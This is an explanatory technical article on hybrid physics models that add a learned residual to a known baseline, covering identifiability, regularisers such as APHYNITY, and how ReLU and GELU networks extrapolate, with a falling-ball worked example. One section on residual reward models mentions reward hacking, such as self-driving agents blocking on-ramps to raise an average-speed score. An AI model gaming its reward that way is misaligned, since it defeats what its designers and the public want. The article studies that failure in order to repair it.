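# Hybrid physics models with a learned residual: how they extrapolate, and what that implies for residual reward models

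## What a hybrid model is and what extrapolation means

A hybrid model, or grey-box model, combines equations from established science with a component fitted to data, usually a neural network. The scientific part is called the baseline. When the learned part is a correction added to the baseline's output, it is called the residual. Engineers build hybrid models when they understand only part of a system well.

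A bioreactor, a vessel in which living cells grow, is a typical case. Whatever mass enters the vessel must leave it or stay in it, and chemistry fixes the proportions in which substances react. The cells' growth rate at a given temperature and concentration is much harder to derive. *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to keep the mass balances as fixed equations, learn the growth rate from measurements, and insert it into those equations.

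Equations alone stay wrong if they contain a wrong assumption, however many measurements are collected. A purely learned model needs data on all the combinations of conditions that matter, and data can be expensive. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) reports that a single 250-millilitre run with mammalian cells costs several hundred dollars. In one of its examples, three factors influence a response, and a high and a low setting of each are enough to reveal their effects and interactions. Testing every combination takes 2³ = 8 experiments, but only four are needed if theory already supplies the effect of one factor.

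### The main forms

The simplest design is the additive hybrid:

y = f(x; θ) + g(x)

Here x is the inputs, f the baseline, θ the baseline's parameters (constants such as a drag coefficient) and g the residual. The residual is trained to predict the gap between the baseline's prediction and the measurement. Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024), in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*, call this the "delta model" and list uses in chemical processing, groundwater flow and turbulence. It is appealing partly because the baseline works before there are any data, and engineers can add the residual later without rebuilding the baseline.

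A multiplicative hybrid scales the baseline instead of shifting it:

y = f(x; θ) · g(x)

For positive quantities, taking logarithms turns this back into a sum, so the choice between the two is largely a choice about whether the baseline's error behaves like an offset or like a percentage. Schweidtmann and colleagues give a case in which the form also helps with extrapolation. Theory says that the response rises with x₃ and then levels off, as x₃/(x₃ + p) for some constant p, while the effects of x₁ and x₂ are unknown:

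y = x₃/(x₃ + p) · g(x₁, x₂)

This model can predict at untested values of x₃ because x₃ is not an input to the network, but only where the levelling-off law still holds. Its predictions may be unreliable at new values of x₁ or x₂.

In a parameter-learning hybrid, the network sets the constants inside the baseline's equations:

y = f(x; θ(x))

Schweidtmann and colleagues illustrate it with a reaction whose catalyst slowly loses its activity. The concentration of the reactant follows c = c₀e^(−kt), where c₀ is the starting concentration and t is time. The rate k is no longer constant, so a network estimates it from temperature, concentration and time. The equation limits the effect of a bad estimate because the concentration stays positive for any finite k the network returns. A residual added directly to c could make it negative.

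The same knowledge can also be expressed as a rate of change, dc/dt = −kc, which a solver integrates over time. This form is more common in chemical engineering, where most known laws are differential equations. An additive correction can be applied to either the final output or the rate. If it is applied to the rate, its errors pass through the solver and accumulate.

### The promise of 1992

Researchers usually trace the field to the 1992 paper *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, in which Psichogios and Ungar modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, one that receives nutrients during the run. They had a partial first-principles model and used a neural network to estimate the process parameters they could not measure. Schweidtmann and colleagues credit the paper with showing that built-in knowledge can improve a network's extrapolation, reduce the data it needs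 and give engineers more insight into the process, the three benefits that researchers have cited in favour of hybrid models ever since.

*Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) gives a recent example where the promise held. A network supplies only the effective contribution of radicals, the reactive molecules that drive the growth of polymer chains, and the balance equations are otherwise fixed. On a recipe absent from training, the root-mean-square error in conversion (the fraction of raw material that has reacted) was 0.013, substantially lower than the purely learned models' error. But the test was fairly easy, since it covered only one new recipe and used a mechanistic simulation as the reference.

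In both of these cases, the network works inside the baseline's equations. A residual added on top may not extrapolate as well, and reviewers disagree about this. Schweidtmann and colleagues expect the additive form to extrapolate poorly in general, because there is little reason for the network to describe the system outside the conditions it was trained on. They think its benefit lies inside the training range, but they allow an exception when the residual's own inputs stay within the range it was trained on while the baseline extrapolates.

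Rudolph and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect the physics to determine the prediction where data run out. Their demonstration used an artificial oscillating signal with a stretch of training data missing. Across the gap, the learned correction faded toward zero, so the prediction came mostly from the physics baseline. But their correction was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that, unlike an ordinary neural network, returns to a preset average (here zero) when it has no data nearby.

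A wrong baseline biases the whole model, and Schweidtmann and colleagues note that a hybrid can then do worse than a network with no physics in it.

### A falling body

A ball falling through air is simple enough to follow by hand. Gravity pulls it down and drag slows it. de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, summarise how drag on a sphere behaves: roughly proportional to speed when the ball moves slowly, and roughly proportional to the square of speed when it moves faster. Let v be the downward speed in metres per second, and suppose that the true law combines the two:

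dv/dt = 9.8 − 0.2v − 0.05v²

The 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. The linear drag coefficient is 0.2 per second, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.7 that de Silva and colleagues used for their simulated balls. The quadratic coefficient is 0.05 per metre.

Suppose the modeller has only the first two terms. The baseline is then f(v) = 9.8 − 0.2v, and the residual g(v) has to reproduce the missing −0.05v² from training data at speeds from 0 to 5 m/s.

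Inside that range the missing term is modest. It is zero at rest, −0.2 m/s² at 2 m/s and −1.25 m/s² at 5 m/s, where the baseline alone gives an acceleration about 17% too high. But the ball passes 5 m/s only 0.57 seconds after release. Under the true law it keeps accelerating towards about 12.1 m/s, the terminal speed at which drag balances gravity. So the training data cover less than half the speeds a long fall would produce.

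Real experiments run into the same problem. In 2013 experimenters filmed sports balls dropped from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres up. De Silva and colleagues analysed the footage, and none of the balls appeared to have reached terminal speed before landing. They warn that a model built from measurements in one regime of the fall may not work in another.

### Three ways of leaving the training range

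Extrapolation means using a model outside its training range, the region of inputs and conditions that the training data cover. This can happen in at least three ways.

**New inputs.** The ball and the air are the same, but the speed is 10 m/s, and the training data stop at 5.

**New system parameters.** The same ball is dropped through air half as dense. Quadratic drag is proportional to density, so its coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0.025. At 4 m/s the right correction is now −0.4 m/s², but a residual trained in ordinary air still returns −0.8 m/s². The speed is well inside the training range, and the network's input is the same as it would be in ordinary air.

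In *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020) describe this as a distinction between the "data domain" and the "parameter domain", and note that most earlier research on such shifts dealt only with the data domain. In their experiments on simulated populations, nerve impulses and epidemics, deep learning models forecast badly after a shift in either domain.

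In a study prompted by COVID-19, Wang and colleagues compared six neural networks with an epidemic model built from known equations, with parameters fitted to the data. For one week in July 2020, the epidemic model's mean absolute error on infections was 818, against 4,155 for the best network. For a week in late August, the errors were much closer, at 514 against 559, and some of the networks predicted deaths better than the epidemic model did. The benefit of known structure therefore varied widely between forecasts.

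**Drift from the model's own outputs.** Many models run in a loop, feeding each prediction into the next step. *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction* (Baier, Boukhers and Staab, 2021) describes a hybrid of this kind for ships and quadcopters. A physical model predicts the vehicle's next state, a network adds a correction, and the sum goes back into the physical model. Errors accumulate over the steps and can grow large enough to prevent the network from training. Baier and colleagues therefore trained in two phases, first with the true recorded state at every step and then with the model's own predictions.

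Modellers call a test offline when the model predicts single steps from recorded inputs, and online when its outputs become its later inputs. A model can pass an offline test and still fail online. In the falling-body example with steps of 0.1 seconds, an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² shifts the speed by only 0.01 m/s, but the next step starts from that wrong speed. Under the true law, an error in speed shrinks, because a ball falling slightly too fast also meets more drag. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow, and the model can reach states that the real system never reaches.

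How much accuracy a model loses outside its training range depends a lot on which conditions change. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested large networks trained on simulations of several physical systems. They varied how much the system changed between frames, how complicated the starting state was, and how far ahead the network had to predict. Unfamiliar changes between frames did much more damage than unfamiliar starting states, and in the hardest cases the error was seven to eight times its level under familiar conditions. A single average score would have hidden most of these differences. The researchers varied the change between frames by altering the frame spacing and kept the physical parameters fixed, so the results provide little evidence about new system parameters. The networks also had no physics baseline, and a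 hybrid might do better.

### From physical models to rewards

The additive form has recently been used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical score, the reward. People can rarely write down a score that captures everything they want, so they use a simpler rule, called a proxy reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which might learn to block highway on-ramps. That would raise the score while making traffic worse, a failure known as reward hacking. A residual reward model keeps the proxy and adds a correction learned from human judgements. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*,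 write it as r = r⁰ + r′. The proxy r⁰ can be an engineer's rough formula, code written by a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The residual r′ is a neural network trained on preferences between pairs of short stretches of behaviour.

This is y = f + g with a score in place of a physical quantity, and some of the same reasoning applies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction, "without loss of generality". Any physical system can likewise be written as any baseline plus a correction, so the formula alone guarantees nothing, and the data may not determine how the sum splits between f and g. Researchers in both fields hope that the correction is easier to learn than the whole, and that the baseline stays useful where data are missing.

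Engineers and scientists have been acting on that hope for more than thirty years, and they can often measure how far off a hybrid model was by running the reactor at a new temperature or repeating a fast calculation with a slower, more accurate method. Reward researchers usually can't do this outside artificial test environments, because they can't observe the true reward. They also have more reason to worry about extrapolation, since an agent seeking a higher score may well find behaviour that no human judge has seen. The comparison is weakest at the baseline, because average traffic speed was only ever a proxy for what people wanted from the road, while gravity acts on a ball in the same way at 12 m/s as at 5 m/s.

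## Why data cannot separate the baseline from the residual, and how a split is imposed

An additive hybrid has two parts to learn, the baseline's parameters θ and the residual g, but measurements reveal only the sum f + g. Suppose that f(x; θ) + g(x) fits the data. Take any other parameter value θ′ and define a new residual:

g′(x) = g(x) + f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)

Adding g′ to the baseline with θ′ gives back f(x; θ) + g(x), so the two hybrids make exactly the same predictions. A network flexible enough to learn g can usually learn g′ too. Collecting more data doesn't help choose between θ and θ′, because both hybrids fit any data equally well. In statistical terms, θ is not identifiable. A multiplicative hybrid has the same problem, with g′ = g · f(x; θ)/f(x; θ′) wherever f(x; θ′) is not zero.

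Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, describes the effect on training. Hold θ fixed, train the network's weights φ as well as possible, and record the loss L that remains:

J(θ) = min over φ of L(θ, φ)

If the baseline had to fit the data without a network, the loss would have a clear minimum at the best value of θ. With a flexible network added, the lowest loss achievable at each θ (the profile loss) is almost flat, so the fitted θ depends on the starting values and the optimiser.

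The ambiguity vanishes if the baseline f has no free parameters, because the only residual that fits is then the measured system minus f. This is true of hybrids built on a fixed simulator and of residual reward models with a fixed proxy, although human preferences leave other things about a reward undetermined.

### Three splits of the same fall

The true law for the falling ball was dv/dt = 9.8 − 0.2v − 0.05v². Suppose that the modeller now treats the linear drag coefficient as unknown, so that the baseline is f(v; k) = 9.8 − kv. For any k at all, the residual

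g(v) = (k − 0.2)v − 0.05v²

gives the exact law. Three choices of k, with accelerations in m/s²:

| Drag coefficient k (per second) | Baseline at 5 m/s | Residual at 5 m/s | Sum at 5 m/s | Root-mean-square residual, 0 to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.80 | −2.25 | 7.55 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 8.80 | −1.25 | 7.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.3875 | 7.86 | −0.31 | 7.55 | 0.14 |

With k = 0 the baseline contains no drag, and the network has to learn all of it. The second row has the true coefficient. The third has the coefficient that makes the squared residual smallest when averaged evenly over speeds from 0 to 5 m/s. To find it, write a = k − 0.2. The average of (av − 0.05v²)² is lowest at

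a = 0.05 × (average of v³) / (average of v²) = 0.05 × 31.25 / 8.33 = 0.1875

which gives k = 0.3875, almost twice the true value. Both v and v² rise over the range, so a larger linear term can stand in for most of the missing quadratic one.

Measurements between 0 and 5 m/s cannot distinguish these rows, but the rows may give different predictions at higher speeds. If the residual faded to zero there, the predicted ball would settle at the baseline's terminal speed of 9.8/k. That is 49 m/s with the true coefficient and about 25 m/s with 0.3875, while the real ball settles at 12.1 m/s. Both predictions are far too high, and the true coefficient gives the worse one. A method can therefore recover the right parameter without extrapolating well, and vice versa.

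### Model discrepancy

Statisticians met this problem well before deep learning. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, studied how to learn a simulator's unknown parameters from physical observations. They added a term for the simulator's own error, which statisticians call model discrepancy:

observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

This is an additive hybrid with δ as the residual. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled δ as a zero-mean Gaussian process. Rudolph and colleagues used the same kind of correction in their demonstration, where it decayed to zero.

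Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, examined the approach on a small example, which O'Hagan (2016) describes in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*. A "simple machine" turns effort x into work y. The simulator is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At x = 4, this is about 17% less than it would produce without friction.

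Fitting βx without a discrepancy term gave the wrong efficiency, and more data made the wrong estimate look more certain. With efforts spread from 0.1 to 4, 11 observations gave an estimate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which put the true value more than six standard deviations away. The estimate also depended on the range of efforts observed. With unlimited data, it would be 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2 and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6.

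In O'Hagan's second example, an object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has one parameter for the initial heating rate, with a true value of 10, and one for the cooling, which he sets at 0.413. The estimates from 91 early readings were 10.57 for heating and 0.159 for cooling. When the 91 readings covered a period about four times as long, the estimates were 12.77 and 0.401, so the cooling estimate improved but the heating estimate got worse.

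Adding the Gaussian process to the simple machine made the range of plausible values for β much wider. The range no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still did not include the true value, 0.65. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside the training range, were good and improved with more data. All the data lay below x = 4, and the prediction at x = 6 was acceptable, but more data made no difference to it. Predictions further out were worse.

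O'Hagan explains the failure with the argument at the start of this section: whatever the value of θ, some δ matches reality perfectly. A Bayesian analysis still returns an answer because the prior distributions determine how to weight fits that match the data equally well. That answer is biased unless the real discrepancy is of the kind the prior favours. In the simple machine, the discrepancy is negative everywhere and grows with effort, which is not what one would expect from a process centred on zero.

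A better prior therefore has to contain knowledge about the residual. O'Hagan imposed the facts that δ is zero at x = 0, its slope there is also zero, and its slope is negative at x = 0.5 and at x = 1.5. These facts mean that friction causes no loss at rest, almost none at low effort, and more as effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic priors on the discrepancy. To extrapolate, the modeller also has to know how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

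One such fact is enough to determine k for the falling ball. The slope of the residual at v = 0 is k − 0.2, so a modeller who knows that the missing drag has zero slope at rest can conclude that k = 0.2. No amount of data from 0 to 5 m/s could have determined this value. But the same fact gives no information about the residual at 12 m/s.

*Bayesian Calibration with Adaptive Model Discrepancy* avoids assuming that one parameter value is the true one by linking the settings of the discrepancy term to the model parameters through a function. This is reasonable if θ is only a tuning parameter, but less satisfying if θ is a drag coefficient that an engineer wants to use elsewhere.

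### The smallest residual that fits

Machine-learning researchers have mostly imposed a rule in place of a prior. The best known is APHYNITY, which Yin, Le Guen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Among all the pairs that reproduce the observed dynamics, it selects the one with the smallest residual:

minimise ‖g‖ over θ and g, subject to f(x; θ) + g(x) = the true rate of change

In practice, the training loss is the prediction error plus a penalty on the average of g² over a set of inputs. Penalising the network's weights is different, because small weights don't guarantee a small output.

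Yin and colleagues proved that an optimal pair exists and is unique under certain conditions (noted in Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts, 2023, *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems*). The residual is the difference between the true dynamics and the baseline, so it is smallest when the baseline is as close as possible to the true dynamics. An optimal split exists if the set of functions the baseline can produce always contains a closest one, and it is unique if there is never more than one. A closed, convex set meets both conditions when distance is a mean square. The functions 9.8 − kv form a straight line in the space of functions, which has exactly one point closest to any target. For the ball, that point is k = 0.3875.

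Without convexity, ties can occur. Suppose the modeller knows from the manufacturer that k is either 0.2 or 0.575. Both values are equally far from 0.3875, so the two residuals have the same mean square and the rule doesn't determine which value to use. The theorem also guarantees only a unique baseline function, not unique parameters. If the baseline's drag were pqv, with p and q unknown, many pairs of p and q would give the same unique product.

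So APHYNITY makes the answer unique, and whether the answer is true depends on how the missing physics relates to the baseline. The statistician Matthew Plumlee proposed a closely related condition in 2017, as a prior for the discrepancy term. He required the residual to be orthogonal to the baseline's sensitivities, the derivatives of its output with respect to its parameters:

average over x of g(x) · ∂f(x; θ)/∂θ = 0

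For the ball, the derivative of 9.8 − kv with respect to k is −v, so the average of v · g(v) must be zero. That gives 8.33(k − 0.2) − 0.05 × 31.25 = 0, and k is again 0.3875. The values agree because setting the derivative of the mean squared residual to zero produces the same equation. This rule clearly defines θ as the value that brings the baseline closest to reality, but that value depends on the training range. For speeds spread evenly from 0 to V, k = 0.2 + 0.0375V. Data up to 2 m/s yield 0.275 and data up to 10 m/s yield 0.575, whereas a physical constant should not change with the length of the experiment.

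The rule does return the true parameter if the missing term is orthogonal to the sensitivities, and experiments on swinging and vibrating systems fit this well. Takeishi simulated a pendulum with friction, using a baseline that included everything except the friction. A penalty on the size of the residual cut the error in the estimated frequency from 0.0199 to 0.00037. Friction depends on the pendulum's velocity and the restoring force on its angle. The two peak at different moments of the swing, so they overlap little and are easier to separate. However, the penalty also raised the prediction error from 0.091 to 0.431.

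The penalty failed on a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches. The baseline contained only the part of the force proportional to displacement, so the residual had to supply friction and a cubic term. The error in the stiffness parameter was 0.187 with the penalty and 0.013 with Takeishi's own method, although the prediction errors were almost the same (0.068 and 0.064). The cause is probably the same as for the falling ball. Displacement and its cube rise and fall together, so minimizing the residual shifts part of the cubic force into the linear coefficient.

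Results conflict on a third system, in which two chemicals react and diffuse, with the diffusion as the baseline. In Takeishi's simulations, the penalty reduced the error in the diffusion coefficients from 0.00093 to 0.00013. When Claes and colleagues simulated the system, APHYNITY's regulariser made the squared error of the baseline term nearly fifty times larger. They did not tune the settings for this system, and they conclude that such penalties are very sensitive to how heavily they are weighted.

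Hybrid autoencoders need a different penalty. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and reconstructs the observation from them. In the hybrid version, some of those numbers are physical parameters, and the reconstruction passes through known equations. The network may transform the output of the equations instead of adding to it, so there may be no separate term g whose size the loss can penalise. In 2021, Takeishi and Kalousis penalised the difference between the output of the full model and the output of a reduced model in which they had disabled the network or replaced it with something simpler.

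If the network only adds to the baseline, that difference is g and the penalty is the same as APHYNITY's. Its guarantee is therefore no stronger than APHYNITY's, and the result also depends on which reduced model the designer picks. When Takeishi applied the penalty to images of a pendulum, the frequency error fell only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.117. On measurements from a small wind tunnel, the penalty reduced the parameter error from 0.696 to 0.044.

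### Fitting the baseline first

An older approach is to fit the baseline alone, freeze it, and train the residual on the remaining error. This gives a definite split with no penalty to tune. For the ball, least squares on evenly spread speeds would again give 0.3875, because fitting the baseline alone minimises the same squared gap.

Claes and colleagues worked out that the approach finds the true baseline if the residual depends on different inputs from the baseline and the two sets of inputs are statistically independent. The residual then acts as noise around a constant level, and the modeller can account for the constant by adding an adjustable offset to the baseline.

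They also built a case that breaks the second condition. The true law is y = −0.5x₀ + x₁ plus noise, and the baseline is βx₀ with β unknown. The two inputs have a covariance of 2.25, and x₀ has a variance of 2, so fitting the baseline alone gives on average

−0.5 + 2.25/2 = 0.625

This has the wrong sign, because the fit attributes the effect of x₁ to x₀. With a neural network as the residual and 50 training points, the average error in β was 224%. A second method, which alternated between small updates to the baseline and to the network, only reduced it to 187%. The hybrids' squared prediction error was still 0.30 in both cases, close to the noise level of 0.25, because the network had learned to cancel the error in β.

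The remedy that Claes and colleagues propose uses partial dependence, a standard way to measure how one input affects a model's predictions on average. It has four steps:

1. Train a flexible model on all the inputs, with no baseline.
2. For each observed value of x₀, average this model's predictions over the recorded values of the other inputs.
3. Fit the baseline to the resulting curve.
4. Train the flexible model again on the remaining error, and repeat the fitting of both parts several times.

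Averaging over all the recorded values of x₁, regardless of their x₀, breaks the link between the two inputs. This reduced the error in β to 26%, with the prediction error still at 0.30. Removing x₀ from the network's inputs was simpler and worked better here. When Claes and colleagues did this, alternating training brought the error in β to 16%. The network could no longer imitate the baseline, which removed the ambiguity.

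Both fixes rely on the residual having inputs that the baseline doesn't use. Partial dependence recovered the baseline term almost perfectly in a simulated pendulum with friction and in a predator–prey system, where the missing physics involved different variables from the baseline. In the reaction–diffusion system, the missing reactions depend on the same concentrations as the diffusion, and partial dependence had 140 times the squared error of plain joint training. The falling ball is a worse case still because speed is the only input, so the method has no other variable to average over and amounts to fitting the baseline first.

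Some modellers fit the baseline first but freeze it for only part of the training. In *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics*, Carli, Clement and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid model to imitate a large simulation of how electric lorries and charging stations spread. They first found a short set of equations, then froze them and trained a network on the residual. The network's output layer started at zero, so it initially added no correction. Finally, they trained the equations and the network together.

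That last phase brings the ambiguity back, although the starting point probably keeps the equations near their first fit. Carli and colleagues monitor the size of the residual relative to the baseline and treat a small ratio as a sign that the model is interpretable. A small ratio does suggest that the equations account for most of the prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the coefficients are right. For the falling ball, the ratio is lower with a coefficient of 0.3875 than with the true value of 0.2.

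### Preferring a simple residual

Takeishi's method replaces the smallest residual with the simplest. The idea is that a wrong θ leaves the network with an awkward leftover function, which only a finely tuned set of weights can reproduce. A small change to those weights would then spoil the fit. With the right θ the leftover should be simpler, and many nearby settings of the weights should work about equally well. The method therefore looks for flat regions of the loss, using a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation:

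minimise over θ and φ the largest value of L(θ, φ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At each step, the training program shifts the network's weights φ a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights, and uses that gradient to update both φ and the physics parameters θ. Takeishi shifts only φ. Flatness in θ would be a bad sign, since it would mean that many values of θ fit equally well. On the pendulum with friction, one version of the method had a frequency error of 0.0037 when it shifted only φ, and ten times that when it also shifted θ.

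Unlike a penalty on g, this works for any architecture. Takeishi tested three versions on four simulated systems and two laboratory rigs. In the wind tunnel, the best version reduced the parameter error from 0.696 with ordinary training to 0.019, but reduced the prediction error only from 53.1 to 50.9. The true parameter value is unknown, so the parameter error is measured against a reference value that the rig's builders suggested. A modeller who looked only at predictions would have had little reason to suspect the ordinarily trained model. In the light tunnel, where the task was to predict images, the nine estimated parameters moved much closer to their reference values, but the predicted images became less accurate.

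On the pendulum and reaction–diffusion systems, simple penalties recovered the parameters better than the method did. There is also no general proof that the simplest residual goes with the true θ. In an appendix, Takeishi derives a condition under which it does, which is roughly that the share of network weights that fit well must be sufficiently larger with the true θ than with any wrong θ. He doesn't establish when real problems satisfy this condition. For the ball, it would depend on whether −0.05v² is simpler for a particular network than 0.1875v − 0.05v², which may vary between networks. Takeishi accepts that the method need not find the correct value of θ and doubts that a "correct" value always exists.

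### Comparing several systems

New data can determine the split if they come from systems that differ in a known way. If the ball is dropped again in the half-density air of the earlier example, its acceleration at any given speed differs by 0.025v². A modeller who knows that only the quadratic drag depends on density can double this difference to get the whole missing term. The remaining drag is 0.2v, so k = 0.2. This conclusion still depends on knowing what the change in density affects.

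*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) uses groups of related systems in a more automatic way. Its models explain each recording with two sets of hidden variables. One set holds physical parameters, such as a pendulum's natural frequency. The second set is abstract, and a network uses it to model physics missing from the baseline, such as friction and an outside driving force.

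The abstract variables are not identifiable, because their values can always be scrambled without changing their overall distribution, and a flexible network can learn to undo the scrambling, so the recordings look the same. Ye and colleagues take this result from earlier theory on general networks. They argue that it does not extend to the physical parameters, because a fixed equation can't undo such a scrambling, though an overly flexible network may still take over the equation's role during training.

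The protection seems incomplete, because the network could still take over part of a pendulum's restoring force. At angle φ, that force is proportional to ω² sin φ, where ω is the natural frequency. If the network added c · sin φ for every pendulum and each ω² fell by c, the predicted motion would not change. Only the assumed distribution of frequencies would make this split less likely.

Their remedy is meta-learning, which here means training on many small groups of recordings, with each group taken from a single system. To explain a new recording, the model first uses a few others from the same group to estimate the likely values of the abstract variables. Ye and colleagues prove that this method determines those variables' statistics up to a linear transformation under some technical conditions, including that different hidden values never produce the same noise-free recording and that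 the data include enough distinct systems. With d abstract variables, each described by e statistics, the minimum is d·e + 1 systems. Their pendulum has three abstract variables (the friction and the strength and frequency of the driving force), each with a mean and a variance, so it needs 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In a test, the correlation between the learned and true variables passed 0.85 at seven systems and levelled off from eight.

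The full experiment on this pendulum compared the method with a hybrid autoencoder and a version of APHYNITY that Ye and colleagues had adapted to data from many systems:

| | APHYNITY | Hybrid autoencoder | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, natural frequency | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Correlation with true abstract variables | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Squared error, reconstructing a recording | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
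| Squared error, same pendulum from a new start | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

The autoencoder reconstructed the recordings slightly better than the meta-learning model, but its error was 25 times larger when the same pendulum started from another position. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right variables. On videos of a real double pendulum, where the true values are unknown, the two older methods again reconstructed well but predicted badly.

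The correlation of 0.99 allows for linear mixing of the variables. Under a stricter measure that matches them one to one, the score on the forced pendulum was only 0.55, though still higher than for the other two methods. The method improved estimates of the physical parameter less reliably. On a simulated double pendulum, the parameter's squared error was 0.385, against 0.397 for the autoencoder. This is consistent with the theorem, which makes the network's variables nearly unique but guarantees nothing about the baseline's parameters. The method also requires knowing which recordings belong together, or at least a reasonable guess, such as using the ones immediately before.

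### Limiting the network to what the data can determine

The ambiguity arises only if the network can represent g′. A small enough network can't, but it is hard to know how small it must be. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, use parameter uncertainty to decide. They consider only networks with at least four observations per trainable parameter, and write each one as an explicit formula inside the differential equations. After fitting, they calculate a confidence interval for every parameter, including the network's weights. They rank the candidates on accuracy, size and the width of these intervals, and can then remove weights that are both small and poorly determined.

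The intervals come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly and how distinctly each parameter affects the predictions. In the falling-ball example, let the baseline be 9.8 − kv and the residual c₁v + c₂v². Raising k and c₁ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so the matrix has no inverse and neither parameter has a finite interval. The matrix reveals this ambiguity but does not determine the right split. Dropping c₁ gives k a finite interval around the true value, 0.2, because the missing term happens to be purely quadratic. If the modeller allowed only a cubic residual, k would also have a finite interval, but around a wrong value.

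Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto tested the procedure on four simulated systems and compared it with the usual practice of choosing a network by its predictive error. In one system, the epidemic equations were known, but a network had to infer a time-varying transmission rate from the number of infected people alone. The conventional hybrid followed the epidemic to within about 1%, but its transmission rate was off by 20%. The new procedure selected a model with 8 trainable parameters instead of 34, which reduced the error in the transmission rate to 0.16%. The procedure did recover the true rate, but it helped that the epidemic equations were exactly right and only one function of time was missing.

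The width of the confidence intervals depended heavily on the choice of experiments. With 60 measurements from a single outbreak, the widest interval in the epidemic model was 1,757%. Following the outbreak for longer, with 80 measurements, reduced it to 474%. When the 80 measurements came from two outbreaks with different starting conditions, it was 17%. In an oscillator with one known equation and one learned equation, the widest interval also fell, from 881% to 278%, when the same number of measurements came from two starting points instead of one.

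It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the identifiability criterion itself, because Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto compared two complete workflows that also differed in how they fitted the models. In the epidemic test, the small network that their procedure selected was also a candidate in the conventional workflow, but it recovered the transmission rate less accurately there.

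## What a learned residual does outside its training range

Inside the training range, every split that fits the data gives the same predictions. Outside it, the predictions depend on how the residual continues, which the data also don't determine. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any chosen tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Its example is the sine function and the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates sine near zero. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9.

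A trained model still returns one definite answer at 2π. Which answer it returns depends largely on the type of learner.

### Networks that continue in a straight line

Each unit in a neural network passes its input through a fixed curve, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. With one layer of such units, a residual that depends on speed has the form

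g(v) = b + Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢv + cᵢ)

Each unit switches on or off at one speed, its breakpoint. Beyond the last breakpoint, every unit is either off or changing at a constant rate, so g is exactly a straight line.

The formula doesn't determine how far from the data the line begins, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it begins almost immediately. They trained ReLU networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the data. In every case, the lines explained more than 99% of the variation in those predictions. They also proved a version of the result for an idealised two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained in tiny steps. Along any direction from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/t at distance t.

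ReLU networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but did well on linear ones. Extrapolating even a linear function required training data in all directions around the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, the errors were much larger.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Exactness at Inference*, where they trained small networks on y = x² for x from −3 to 3. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. They also tested GELU, a smoother activation common in language models. Of 15 trained GELU networks, 14 grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but these networks contained units facing in both directions. One of these networks returned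 about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was the most accurate of the three types tested, so the choice of activation can improve accuracy a little way beyond the training data, even if the prediction eventually fails.

### Networks that level off

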